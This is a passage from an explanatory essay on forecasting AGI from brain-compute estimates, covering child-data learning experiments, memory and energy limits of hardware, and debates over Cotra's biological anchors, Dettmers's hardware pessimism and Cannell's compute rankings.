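The rules limit data but not computation, and yet BabyLM models use very little computation. The one that *Filling in the Mechanisms* studies has the same design as GPT-2 small, with about 124 million weights. Reading 100 million words ten times takes it about

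6 × (1.24 × 10⁸) × 10⁹ ≈ 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

which is less than a millionth of 10²⁴. So these models match a child's words but not the size of the child's brain or the computation it performs. If Shulman and Cannell are right that brains learn efficiently because they are so large, a small BabyLM model isn't a fair test of what a machine could learn from 100 million words.

### One child's view

Researchers have also trained models on what children see and hear, recorded by head-mounted cameras. In a 2024 study, Vong and colleagues used 61 hours of video from one child, about five days of a toddler's waking life. They trained a network to match video frames with the words an adult was saying at the time. It learned to connect words with the objects they refer to and could recognise new examples of those objects, though nobody had told it which object each word meant.

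The result shows that a general learning method can learn some word meanings from ordinary childhood experience, without a built-in dictionary. But one child's recordings are a small sample, and *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) notes that researchers still question how robust and general this kind of learning is. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning through a child's egocentric input* (2025) used automatic transcription to obtain seven times as much training data, enough to repeat the experiment with three children.

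Newer projects use more video. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) trains on 478 hours of recordings from the same three children, who wore a camera for about two hours a week between the ages of roughly 6 and 32 months. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) uses 868 hours, mostly from 34 children. In its strictest test, a model is trained on 132 hours from one child. The paper also trains a model on 132 hours chosen at random from all the children, to separate the effect of less video from the effect of seeing only one child's surroundings.

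These models learn from less experience than a child has, but they also learn much less. Matching words to objects is only a small part of what a two-year-old can do. The recordings also leave out touch and can't respond to the learner, so a model can watch someone drop a cup but can't drop one itself and try again, as a child can.

*Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) also points out that researchers usually shuffle the recordings and train on them many times, while a child experiences each moment once and in order. It cites Bowers's argument that such differences undermine any conclusions about how children learn. The differences matter if we want to know whether a network could learn from experience as it happens, but less if we only want to know whether it can learn something from this much data.

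### Learning a new game

Cotra used Claude Fable's 50-hour run through *Pokémon FireRed* to compare how much computation a ten-year-old and an AI model need to learn something new. Assuming that the child's brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and the model uses perhaps 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, Cotra concluded that Claude seemed significantly more efficient at learning the game.

One figure is per second and the other is per token, so we can't compare them until we know how many tokens Claude processed. If the child also takes 50 hours, the brain's total is

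10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 180,000 s = 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Claude could process 450 million tokens before it used as much computation as the child. If it only wrote text, continuously at 60 tokens a second, it would produce about 11 million tokens and use a fortieth of the child's total. But it also has to read the state of the game and its own notes. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, took about 112,000 steps to finish *Pokémon Red*. Over that many steps, Claude would match the child's total if it processed about 4,000 tokens per step.

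Computation per token is also uncertain. Nesov's estimate of 1.3 trillion active weights implies 2.6 × 10¹² FLOP per token for the largest 2026 models. At that rate, Claude could process only about 600 tokens per step before using more computation than the child. The brain's computation is even more uncertain. At 10¹³ FLOP/s, the child would need a hundredth as much computation, and at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a hundred times as much. Cotra's conclusion is plausible, but these figures aren't precise enough to establish it.

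It also covers only the time spent playing. A ten-year-old's brain has already performed about 3 × 10²³ FLOP since birth. If Fable took about 10²⁷ FLOP to train, that is about 3,000 times as much. A company that wants a trained model to pick up a new task cares about the computation used while playing, but someone asking how much computation it takes to learn what a child knows should count the earlier learning too.

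We would also need to know how much Claude learned while playing. People have written a great deal about the *Pokémon* games, so Claude may have read detailed guides during training. A better test would measure how fast both players improve at a game that neither knows. Cotra made another prediction, about *Slay the Spire 2*, partly because it gives a model less to memorise than the first game in the series. AI agents using software made for the game won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty but none of 21 runs two levels higher. Cotra judged this well below what a top player could do after 50 hours, though the agents probably hadn't had as much practice.

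### Learning on the job

Claude's weights don't normally change while it plays a game. Whatever it learns about the game has to be in its context, the text and images it can currently use, or in notes it can reread. Researchers call this in-context learning. When a person learns a game, the connections in their brain also change, and they can still use what they learned years later without notes. Continual learning is a system's ability to keep learning in this lasting way after it starts work.

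Some people think this is the main thing missing from current AI. Byrnes calls it "absolutely critical for real AGI". A new employee may need only a few corrections to learn how a company does things, and after a year will know much that isn't written down. If a model needed hundreds of repetitions of each correction before its behaviour changed, most employers wouldn't want to teach it. Learning from few examples matters especially for research, where nobody can provide thousands of examples of a new idea.

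Continual learning wouldn't necessarily take too much computation. By the rules of thumb above, a model that updated its weights on every token would need about three times as much as one that never updated them. The harder problem is that neural networks tend to lose old skills when they train on new material, which is one reason researchers shuffle their data. A company would also have to store and check a different version of the model for each customer, and might have to start again whenever it released a better model.

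In-context learning may be enough for many jobs. A model can keep notes, search old conversations and read a company's documents much faster than a new employee could. Companies also release new models every few months, and can train them on earlier models' work. Even if each of a million copies encountered a rare problem only once, the next model could learn from all million examples. This could make up for poor sample efficiency when many people have similar problems. It would help much less with one customer's unusual habits, or with a discovery that only one copy has made.

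In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander argues that even if continual learning requires a new kind of AI, this wouldn't put AGI far in the future. The delay would depend on how much of the present design researchers had to replace. Alexander lists the main discoveries that led to today's language models, including modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and models that reason step by step in 2024. Continual learning could be another, and researchers wouldn't have to start again from the ideas of the 1950s.

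We can't predict from this history how long the next discovery will take, because we remember recent advances more easily and may be counting smaller ones. But the need for new ideas isn't by itself a reason to expect decades of delay. The reply to *Foom & Doom 1* adds that researchers might combine a more brain-like method with language models. The new system could then learn from its own experience without first acquiring everything that existing models have already learned.

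## Can computer hardware supply the memory, speed and energy needed?

A computer may perform enough operations per second to do a brain's work and still be unable to do it, because it must also store and move the numbers those operations use. According to Carlsmith, memory and communication are often the real limits in AI and brain modelling. Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synaptic weights of his large brain simulation, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's wiring at every time step.

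Even the fastest supercomputer can lose most of its speed this way. In June 2026, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), China's LineShine ranked first on HPL, a test that solves equations using a full grid of numbers, with 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. It also ranked first on HPCG, which uses a grid of mostly zeros and so spends much more of its time fetching data, but it reached only 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, or 1% of its HPL speed.

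### Moving numbers to the arithmetic

Ordinary chips keep most of their data in memory separate from the units that do arithmetic. The link between the two limits the chip's speed, a problem engineers call the von Neumann bottleneck. Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, quotes Cannell's figures for a 2022 graphics chip, which could perform up to 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second but fetch only about 10¹² bytes per second from its main memory.

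The effect of this gap depends on how often a program reuses each number it fetches. Suppose a language model stores each weight in one byte and writes for a single user. For each token, the chip fetches each weight and uses it for one multiplication and one addition, so it can perform only 2 × 10¹² operations per second, 0.2% of its top speed. If the model writes for 500 users at once, the chip can use each weight 500 times per fetch and reach full speed. This is why AI companies process many requests together.

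Synapses store information and compute with it in the same place, so the brain never has to move its weights. It only has to send each neuron's output to other neurons. *Brain Efficiency* (Cannell, 2022) estimates that this requires moving about 10,000 times fewer values than moving the weights would. A graphics chip running one brain-sized network would have to move 10¹⁵ bits about 3 centimetres at every step, which takes about 3,000 joules. At 100 steps a second, that is 300 kilowatts, compared with about 20 watts for the brain.

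Most neurons are silent at any moment, so in principle a computer could save work by skipping them. But each spike affects thousands of neurons whose data is scattered across memory, and graphics chips are fastest when they read neighbouring numbers in blocks and perform the same operation on all of them. Cannell calculates that if 10¹⁴ spikes pass through synapses per second, fetching one byte for each would take 100 gaming cards. Byrnes thinks a single card of the same kind could run an AGI.

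Some engineers are trying to build "neuromorphic" chips, which put memory and arithmetic together as the brain does. One design is a grid of crossing wires with a small device at each crossing. Each device's electrical properties represent a weight, so the grid can multiply incoming signals by the weights without fetching them from separate memory. Such chips could make a brain-like AGI much cheaper to run, but language models already need much less fetching per user when they serve many users at once, because each fetched weight is used for all of them.

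### How much does a person remember?

Byrnes doubts that a computer would have to fetch a number for every synapse, because an adult brain may store far less information than its synapses could hold. To estimate how much it stores, Byrnes starts with GPT-3, guessing that it would fit in about 100 gigabytes (GB) after compression. If GPT-3 stores 100 times as much information as a person does about subjects such as vocabulary, celebrities and insects, the person stores about 1 GB of it. That kind of knowledge takes up perhaps a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would store about 10 GB.

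This is about what a person would accumulate by permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years, and it amounts to less than a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Byrnes suggests that the brain needs many synapses to hold the same information because each synapse can take part in only a few calculations. In the visual cortex, for example, hundreds of thousands of small patches may each have to learn separately to detect edges, whereas an artificial network can learn this once and apply it everywhere.

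In June 2024, Byrnes raised the limit to 100 GB after a reader pointed out how much people with exceptional memories can remember. Kim Peek reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word, which could take 3 GB even as compressed text. Byrnes says the correction makes little difference to the conclusion that a gaming PC would probably be enough. But the card in that PC, an RTX 4090, has 24 GB of memory. It could hold 10 GB and read all of it 100 times a second, but it couldn't hold 100 GB.

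Byrnes's better defence is that people seem to use very little of their memory at once. Someone looking at a painting may not connect it with a silly drawing from school until a friend mentions the drawing. If the brain searched all its memories several times a second, nobody would need such reminders. A computer could likewise keep most of its knowledge in slower, cheaper memory and fetch only what it needs.

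Cannell objects that compressing information makes it harder to use. For example, a program can store a three-dimensional scene as a small neural network, but it must run the whole network to find the colour of one point. If it stores the scene as a larger, well-organised table, it can look up the same point in a few steps. Cannell thinks the brain is like the table, so a machine that stored a person's knowledge in 10 GB would need far more computation to use it than the brain does.

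Byrnes replies that if this were true, the brain should get more thinking out of each operation than GPT-3 does, but estimates that the brain's language areas perform 3 × 10¹² operations in the 0.3 seconds that a thought might take, while GPT-3 needs 3 × 10¹¹ to process one token and learn from it. The usual rule of 6 FLOP per weight gives about 10¹² for GPT-3, so GPT-3's advantage is probably nearer threefold than tenfold. Cannell considers the two roughly equal, given the uncertainty. This comparison doesn't suggest that the brain's way of storing information saves much computation, but it depends on the guess that one token is worth about as much as one thought.

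Byrnes also concedes that a learner needs more memory than its finished knowledge takes up. It may have to keep track of a huge number of possible explanations, nearly all of them false, until it has enough evidence to choose among them. This may be why researchers often get better results by training a large model and then compressing it than by training a small one. An AGI that keeps learning on the job might need some of this extra space permanently.

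Estimates of the memory needed therefore differ enormously. The table shows how many Nvidia H100 chips, with 80 GB each, would hold each amount.

| What the computer stores | Memory | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| A person's knowledge, Byrnes's first estimate | 10 GB | 1 |
| A person's knowledge, corrected estimate | 100 GB | 2 |
| A model with 10 trillion weights of 4 bits | 5,000 GB | 63 |
| 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses of 5 bits each (Cannell) | 125,000 GB | about 1,600 |
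| Izhikevich's simulation | 10 million GB | 125,000 |

AI companies already have clusters of more than 100,000 chips, so memory should not prevent them from running a first AGI, unless the AGI has to be as detailed as Izhikevich's simulation. Memory could still prevent people from running one at home. Each copy also needs less hardware if many copies share the same weights. Cannell estimates that the thousand or so chips needed to hold one brain-sized network could run about a thousand copies of it at once. But those copies couldn't each learn different things in a lasting way, as people do, unless the changes to the weights were small enough to store separately for each copy.

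### Counting messages instead of operations

We can also compare brains and computers by how fast they move information. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, does this for the research group AI Impacts using traversed edges per second (TEPS). TEPS is the number of connections, or edges, that a computer follows each second in a benchmark where it searches a large network of connected points.

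Nobody can run the benchmark on a brain, but each spike that crosses a synapse can count as one traversed edge. Grace multiplies 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second and estimates that the brain performs between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ traversed edges per second (TEPS). The best supercomputer on this benchmark in 2015 reached 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS, so by this estimate the brain was between roughly equal to it and about thirty times faster.

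Computers have since reached the upper part of this range. Japan's Fugaku has scored 2 × 10¹⁴ TEPS on the Graph500 list, and Nvidia later reported 4.1 × 10¹⁴ from 8,192 H100 chips. That is about 5 × 10¹⁰ per chip, so matching the brain would take 360 to 12,800 chips. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, that would cost $720 to $26,000 an hour. Grace had expected the price to fall to $100 an hour between 2022 and 2029. Smaller clusters may do better per chip, because communication between chips gets harder as a machine grows.

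TEPS is a better guide than FLOP/s for anyone who wants to copy the brain's pattern of signals. It is less useful for predicting AGI, since a machine with a different design wouldn't have to send the same messages. TEPS also counts all connections equally, although most of the brain's connections are short and an engineer could put the neurons that communicate most on the same chip.

### An upper limit from the brain's energy use

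The brain's energy supply limits how much computation it can be doing. Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, states that erasing one bit of information releases at least

k × T × ln 2

of energy as heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.4 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree. Before the erasure, the bit could be 0 or 1. Afterwards it can only be 0, so the memory has fewer possible states. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the total number of possible states to fall, so the surroundings must gain some, which they do by absorbing heat.

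Most computation erases information. If a computer adds 3 and 5 and keeps only the answer, nobody can tell from the 8 whether the original numbers were 3 and 5 or 2 and 6. At body temperature, each erased bit requires at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain uses about 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

If each useful operation erases at least one bit, then 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s should be enough to match the brain.

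This argument gives a useful upper limit but a poor estimate. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert says that anyone who thinks the brain needs much more than 10²² FLOP/s has to answer it. But he expects the true figure to be much lower, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery just to send one bit along its axon. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel describes biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. Professor Kaplan told Open Philanthropy that using this limit was like using the world's population as an upper limit on the number of fraudulent votes in a US election.

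Even so, the limit casts doubt on the idea that matching the brain requires simulating its chemistry. Sandberg and Bostrom's figures for such simulations run from 10²⁵ to 10⁴³ FLOP/s, far more than the limit would allow the brain to perform. But Landauer's principle doesn't apply to computation that erases no information. Michael Frank, who studies such "reversible" computing, says in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020) that some processes in the brain may be close to reversible, though nobody knows enough to be sure.

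### Is the brain as efficient as a computer can be?

If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts, each one takes about seven million times the energy needed to erase a bit. Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is still within about a factor of ten of the practical limit of energy efficiency, because one synaptic operation involves much more work than erasing a bit.

Cannell compares a synapse to a device that multiplies two 8-bit numbers by letting charged particles flow. The flow is noisy, so 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 particles. On this estimate, all the brain's synapses together need between 0.1 and 1 watt. Cannell also treats a wire as a row of segments, each about a nanometre long, and each segment must use energy to pass on a bit. On this model, the brain's wiring needs about another watt. Cannell puts the brain's actual power at 10 watts, which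 leaves little room to reduce its energy use.

If the brain is nearly as efficient as it could be, computers can match it only when chips are nearly as good as they will ever be. AGI would then arrive near the end of Moore's law, the long trend towards smaller and cheaper transistors, and couldn't improve much afterwards by designing better chips. If the brain were instead a million times less efficient than it could be, progress might continue quickly long after AGI.

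*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (DaemonicSigil, 2023) objects that physics doesn't require this much energy for either computing or moving data. By Landauer's principle, the minimum energy for multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally is about 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure for a synapse. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. Cannell replied that his claim was only about conventional computers, which lose the energy of each signal as heat, and that almost nobody is working on reversible computers.

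But Cannell's model of wires seems to be wrong even for conventional computers. In a 2023 contest to test his claims, one participant calculated that a 100-metre coaxial cable could carry 1.6 × 10¹¹ bits a second while losing about 0.9 watts. Per bit per millimetre, that is less than a hundredth of Cannell's minimum energy. Wires on chips do use about as much energy as Cannell says, but the participant attributed this to practical design constraints. Byrnes, one of the winners, explained that the voltage in a short wire rises along its whole length at once, so the wire doesn't have to copy a bit from one segment to the next. The organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas, became "much more skeptical", according to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*.

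Cannell may still be right that engineers using current methods will struggle to build anything much more efficient than a brain. But this is a prediction about engineering, and a new kind of wire or transistor could prove it wrong.

### How much does electricity matter?

An AGI doesn't have to be as energy-efficient as a brain, because electricity is cheap. Byrnes calculates that a machine using 1,000 times the brain's power would need 20 kilowatts, which would cost about $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. This is less than the minimum wage in many places. A comment on *Brain Efficiency* makes an analogy to flight, where birds travel very far on each calorie, but aircraft burn cheap fuel and are much faster.

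The most efficient supercomputer in June 2026 performed 7.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per watt, according to Nvidia. At that rate, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s takes about 14 kilowatts, and the electricity costs $1.40 an hour. For 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, it costs $140 an hour. That efficiency was measured with high-precision arithmetic, and AI chips need much less energy for the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks mostly use.

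Cannell agrees that energy wouldn't be the main cost of early AGI. The thousand copies on a thousand chips would use about a kilowatt each, which costs around $2,000 a year with cooling, while renting the hardware would cost $5,000 to $20,000 a year, including power. But a billion copies would need 10¹² watts, more than a quarter of the electricity the world now generates, so a power shortage would limit how widely people could use AGI more than it would delay the first one.

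Size matters little for the same reason. Tim Dettmers, who designs efficient methods for running AI models, has argued that silicon can never compute as densely as the brain because it would overheat. This is a serious obstacle to putting an AGI in a robot's head, but a data centre can spread its chips across a building and cool them with water. However, Dettmers also points out that chips become harder to supply with data as the distances grow.

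### Are chips running out of improvements?

Dettmers, who in 2015 estimated the brain's computation at about 10²¹ FLOP/s, argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) that hardware is close to its limits. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but they do much less for the efficiency of moving data. Memory already takes up most of a modern chip's area. Manufacturers could easily make a chip that performs 10¹⁹ operations a second, but they couldn't supply it with data fast enough to make it useful.

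Dettmers thinks graphics chips stopped becoming much better value around 2018, and have since improved mainly through features that can be added only once, such as lower precision. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers lets a chip fetch twice as many numbers in the same time, and moving to 4 bits doubles this again. But only two halvings remain before each number is a single bit, and Dettmers thinks going below 4 bits already loses as much as it gains. Dettmers also expects improvements in how chips are connected to run out in 2026 or 2027. Since each further step in AI performance takes exponentially more resources, Dettmers expected only one or two more years of progress from scaling.

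Dan Fu, who leads the team that writes low-level chip software at the cloud company Together AI, replied a week later that people are wasting most of their hardware. According to Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025), leading training runs use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and models in use often use less than 10%. Fu also calls existing models a "lagging indicator", because companies trained them on older chips and hadn't yet made full use of clusters with more than 100,000 new ones. Together AI sells computing services, so it has an interest in this being true, but low utilisation is a well-known problem.

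The two arguments are more compatible than their titles suggest. As Dettmers points out, chips often sit idle because data reaches them too slowly. But raising their use from 20% to 100% would only multiply useful training compute by five, about one year's recent growth in the training compute of leading models. Sequoia Capital's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI’s Real 100x* reports a much larger estimate by the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who thinks that designing models, software and chips together can turn several twofold gains into a hundredfold one, which would take between six and seven doublings.

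Hardware in 2026 gives Dettmers some support. The most efficient supercomputer in June still ran on Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, although the newer Grace Blackwell generation was already in use. High-precision arithmetic therefore seems to be improving slowly. Companies have also started to use up the gains from lower precision. Most of the setups that the research firm SemiAnalysis tested for running the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 already stored many of its weights in 4 bits.

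But companies can also buy more chips, and new models have benefited from new hardware, as Fu expected. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on Grace Blackwell chips, and Nvidia's chief executive says another 400,000 chips are coming (The Next Web, 2026). According to Cotra's review, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics and theoretical computer science by August 2026, so Dettmers was wrong to suggest that AI might already be reaching a plateau. The prediction about hardware could still come true, because better software may explain much of this progress and the deadline Dettmers gave for scaling is the end of 2027.

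Even then, slower hardware progress would delay AGI rather than rule it out. If each important step in ability needs ten times as much effective compute as the last, and effective compute grows fivefold a year, a step takes about 17 months. If growth falls to 50% a year, a step takes nearly six years. Dettmers rules AGI out partly by requiring it to do physical work as well, and argues that training robots is too expensive because physical data is so hard to collect. A machine that did only cognitive work would avoid that problem.

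## How have AGI forecasts based on the brain turned out?

In a 1988 book, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by about 2010. He estimated how fast the brain computes and extended the trend in computing power to find the year when computers would match it. According to Scott Alexander's 2022 review *Biological Anchors*, on Astral Codex Ten, Moravec put the brain at 10¹³ FLOP/s, and computers reached the speed he had projected for 2010 two years early but weren't intelligent. Jacob Cannell, however, reads the same book as predicting AGI around 2028, in which case the forecast could still come true.

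Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second at each connection. In 2001, he expected $1,000 to buy this much computing power by about 2023, the year Alexander lists as Kurzweil's forecast for human-level AI. In this case the hardware was late too, since the RTX 4090 gaming card cost more than $1,000 in 2022 and reaches only 1/250 of Kurzweil's figure.

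Both men compared the speed of computers with the speed of the brain and left out the computation needed for training. A computer with Moravec's 10¹³ FLOP/s would take about 3,000 years to perform the 10²⁴ FLOP of a human lifetime. Nobody in 1988 also knew of a learning method that could have turned that much computation into human abilities.

### Cotra's six anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020), then at Open Philanthropy, instead estimated training compute to predict when someone could afford to train a "transformative model". In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, she described this as a single model that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did if people ran copies of it everywhere. It would have to be very general, but not necessarily a full AGI.

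Cotra starts with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and multiplies by ten, because engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than evolution's. Paul Christiano briefly compared human-made devices with their natural counterparts and found that the devices typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy. The model would therefore need about 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much as a person does in a second.

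The next step is to estimate the model's size. In typical networks, each weight accounts for 1 to 100 FLOP every time the network runs, and a model working at human speed might run between once every ten seconds and ten times a second. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, it would have 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ weights. Cotra's central estimate is 3 × 10¹⁴. Larger networks need more data, and the trend in existing models suggests that one this large would have to learn from about 10¹³ examples. Then

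training compute = F × H × D

where F is the FLOP per subjective second, D is the number of examples, and H is the training horizon, the number of subjective seconds of experience needed to get one useful learning signal. The central figures for F and D give 10²⁹ × H. Cotra's full calculation uses wide probability distributions in place of single figures, and its results are closer to 10³⁰ × H.

A language model has a very short training horizon, because the next word in its training text immediately shows whether its prediction was right. A company founder may wait years to find out whether a decision was good. If a transformative model had to learn from feedback that slow, each training example would take years of simulated experience, and training would require proportionally more computation.

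Cotra considered the training horizon the largest uncertainty in the forecast. A model might learn most of what it needs by predicting what comes next. A customer service call lasts several minutes, for example, but much of the skill is ordinary English, which a model can learn one word at a time. Or the crucial ability might be learning new skills over months, which a model would have to practise over months too.

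Cotra also tried a mixture of horizons, in which a fraction q of the training data has a horizon of one second, the same fraction of the remainder has a horizon of ten seconds, and so on up to 32 years. If q is 80%, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If q is 20%, it is 4.4 years, and training takes about 150,000 times as much computation.

Cotra therefore used three versions of this calculation with different horizons, along with three other biological anchors. Each weight in the table is the probability that the requirement is roughly what that anchor predicts.

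| Anchor | Assumption | Median training compute with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Learning is roughly as efficient as a child's, after a correction | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized model gets a signal about every 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The model has as many weights as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized model gets a signal about every 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
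| Long horizon | A brain-sized model gets a signal about once a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the work of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that even 10⁴¹ FLOP would be too little. In that case, she assumed transformative AI would not arrive this century.

The lifetime anchor starts with the 10²⁴ FLOP that a human brain performs in a lifetime. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because existing models needed far more experience than people do. GPT-3, for example, had trained on about 100 lifetimes of reading. She then assigned less probability to amounts of compute that companies could already afford, because someone would probably have built a transformative model if those amounts were enough. This raised the median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

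The genome anchor counts each of the human genome's 750 million bytes as one weight. Evolution searched among short genomes that could grow large brains, and there are far fewer of these than there are possible large brains. But testing a genome takes a lifetime, so this anchor has a training horizon of 1 to 32 years. Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly design such a compact network.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that nervous systems have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds, that 10²¹ animals were alive at a typical moment, and that each performed about 10⁴ FLOP/s. Multiplying these gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. The last two figures are for nematodes, tiny worms that vastly outnumber animals with large brains.

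### When could anyone afford it?

In 2020, a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. The medium-horizon anchor would have cost $3 × 10¹⁷, thousands of times the world's yearly economic output. Cotra expected three trends to close the gap:

- The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years.
- Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it approached 1% of the largest economy's output.
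- Better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.

By 2045, after the price of computation has halved ten times, a dollar buys about 10²⁰ FLOP. If the American economy grows by 3% a year, 1% of its output is then about $440 billion, which buys 4 × 10³¹ FLOP. That is just enough for the medium-horizon anchor. Cotra allowed better algorithms to reduce its requirement by at most a factor of 1,000, from 3 × 10³⁴ to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. Cotra's own trends level off gradually, so they give a somewhat later date.

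All the anchors together gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost an 80% chance by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050, and in 2022 moved it to 2040.

In 2022, Alexander changed several of the forecast's assumptions. He gave more weight to the lifetime, long-horizon and evolution anchors, dropped the genome anchor, cut maximum spending to a tenth, and made algorithms improve faster but hardware more slowly. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. The forecast looked robust partly because some of his changes moved the date in opposite directions. The test also couldn't show what would happen if one important rate were badly wrong.

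### Can biology tell us anything about AI?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) argues that forecasting AGI from the brain is a mistake. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can use 20 watts, because we know that cells and chips use energy in completely different ways. Yudkowsky thinks the brain's computation is just as irrelevant to forecasts, because we don't know how the brain uses computation or how the first AGI will.

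Alexander illustrates the objection with a Victorian scientist who wants to predict when spaceships will be invented. The Moon travels through space, so the scientist assumes spaceships will arrive when ships are as large as the Moon. With a suitable doubling time, extrapolating the trend in ship lengths gives a date of exactly 2052.

The comparison with energy is a good reason not to treat the brain's figure as a requirement. But training compute is more closely tied to ability than energy or size is. Training a larger network on more data usually improves it by a fairly predictable amount, whereas giving a program more electricity doesn't make it smarter. The brain could therefore be a useful rough guide even if AGI uses computation quite differently.

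Yudkowsky also argues that AGI will come from new methods, which a steady rate of algorithmic progress can't represent. If better algorithms only halve the computation needed every two or three years, two things follow that seem very unlikely: that methods from before 2017 could have produced a model as good as GPT-2 with about twice the computation, and that the techniques of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion Go program, with 8 to 16 times its computation.

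Christiano replied with results from chess. Two decades of better algorithms had cut the computation needed to win the 1995 computer championship by a factor of about 50. But no realistic amount of extra computation would have let the 1995 winner play as well as the best programs of 2015. The gain from better algorithms therefore depends on the level of performance, because old methods may be only modestly inefficient at what they can already do but useless for reaching a much higher level.

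In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky argues that most of Yudkowsky's critique is about assumptions Cotra never made. In the Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard, but still finds the method useful for setting limits on when AGI will arrive. If training a model larger than the brain by trial and error would produce AGI, then estimating when that training will be possible gives a latest plausible date, because any better method would bring AGI sooner.

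This is a much weaker claim than a forecast of 2052, and easier to defend. Still, the limit isn't firm. Karnofsky points out in *Forecasting transformative AI* that a company would also have to hire researchers and find a way to let the model attempt important tasks an enormous number of times, which might be prohibitively difficult. Similarly, the evolution anchor counts the computation in animals' brains but not what would be needed to simulate the world they lived in.

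Yudkowsky expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, because he thought that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, people would discover a more efficient one first. He also mentioned Platt's law, a joke that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away. Cotra's median was close to that, at 32 years away. But Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates were each 22 years away, and we can't find the error in a calculation just because its result is suspiciously close to 30 years.

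### Ranking brains and networks together

In 2022, Cannell proposed a simpler model, in which a system's ability depends mainly on

P = C × T

where C is the computation per step and T is the number of steps over which it learns. For an animal, P is roughly its lifetime compute. For a network, it is training compute. Cannell listed 17 brains, parts of brains and networks, and argued that the ones with more computation were generally more capable.

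| System | P (operations) |
|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, a worm | 10¹¹ |
| Honey bee | 10¹⁷ |
| AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| AlphaGo | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² |
| VPT, a network that plays *Minecraft* | 5 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Human | 10²⁵ |

Cannell then extended the trend in training compute. By this measure, AI should have matched bees between 2012 and 2016 and ravens between 2016 and 2024, and should match humans between 2026 and 2032. He put the chance of AGI by 2032 at about 75%.

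The list is weaker evidence than it looks. Most people would agree that a raven is smarter than a bee, but it isn't clear how either compares with a program that plays *Minecraft*. The figures are also flexible. Cannell gave the brain's language areas 10²⁴ operations in this model, which puts them above GPT-3, but later compared them with GPT-3 using 10²², which puts them below it.

Training compute alone hasn't been enough to produce AGI. In 2025, xAI's Grok 4 used about 50 times Cannell's figure for a human, but it wasn't an AGI. Cannell had said that computation only limits what a system can do, and that the system also needs enough capacity and data. For example, the computers that secured the cryptocurrency Ethereum had performed 5 × 10²⁸ operations without learning anything. He also said AGI might need new algorithms, but expected researchers to find them soon once experiments on this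 scale were cheap. That prediction remains open until 2032.

### AI that speeds up AI research

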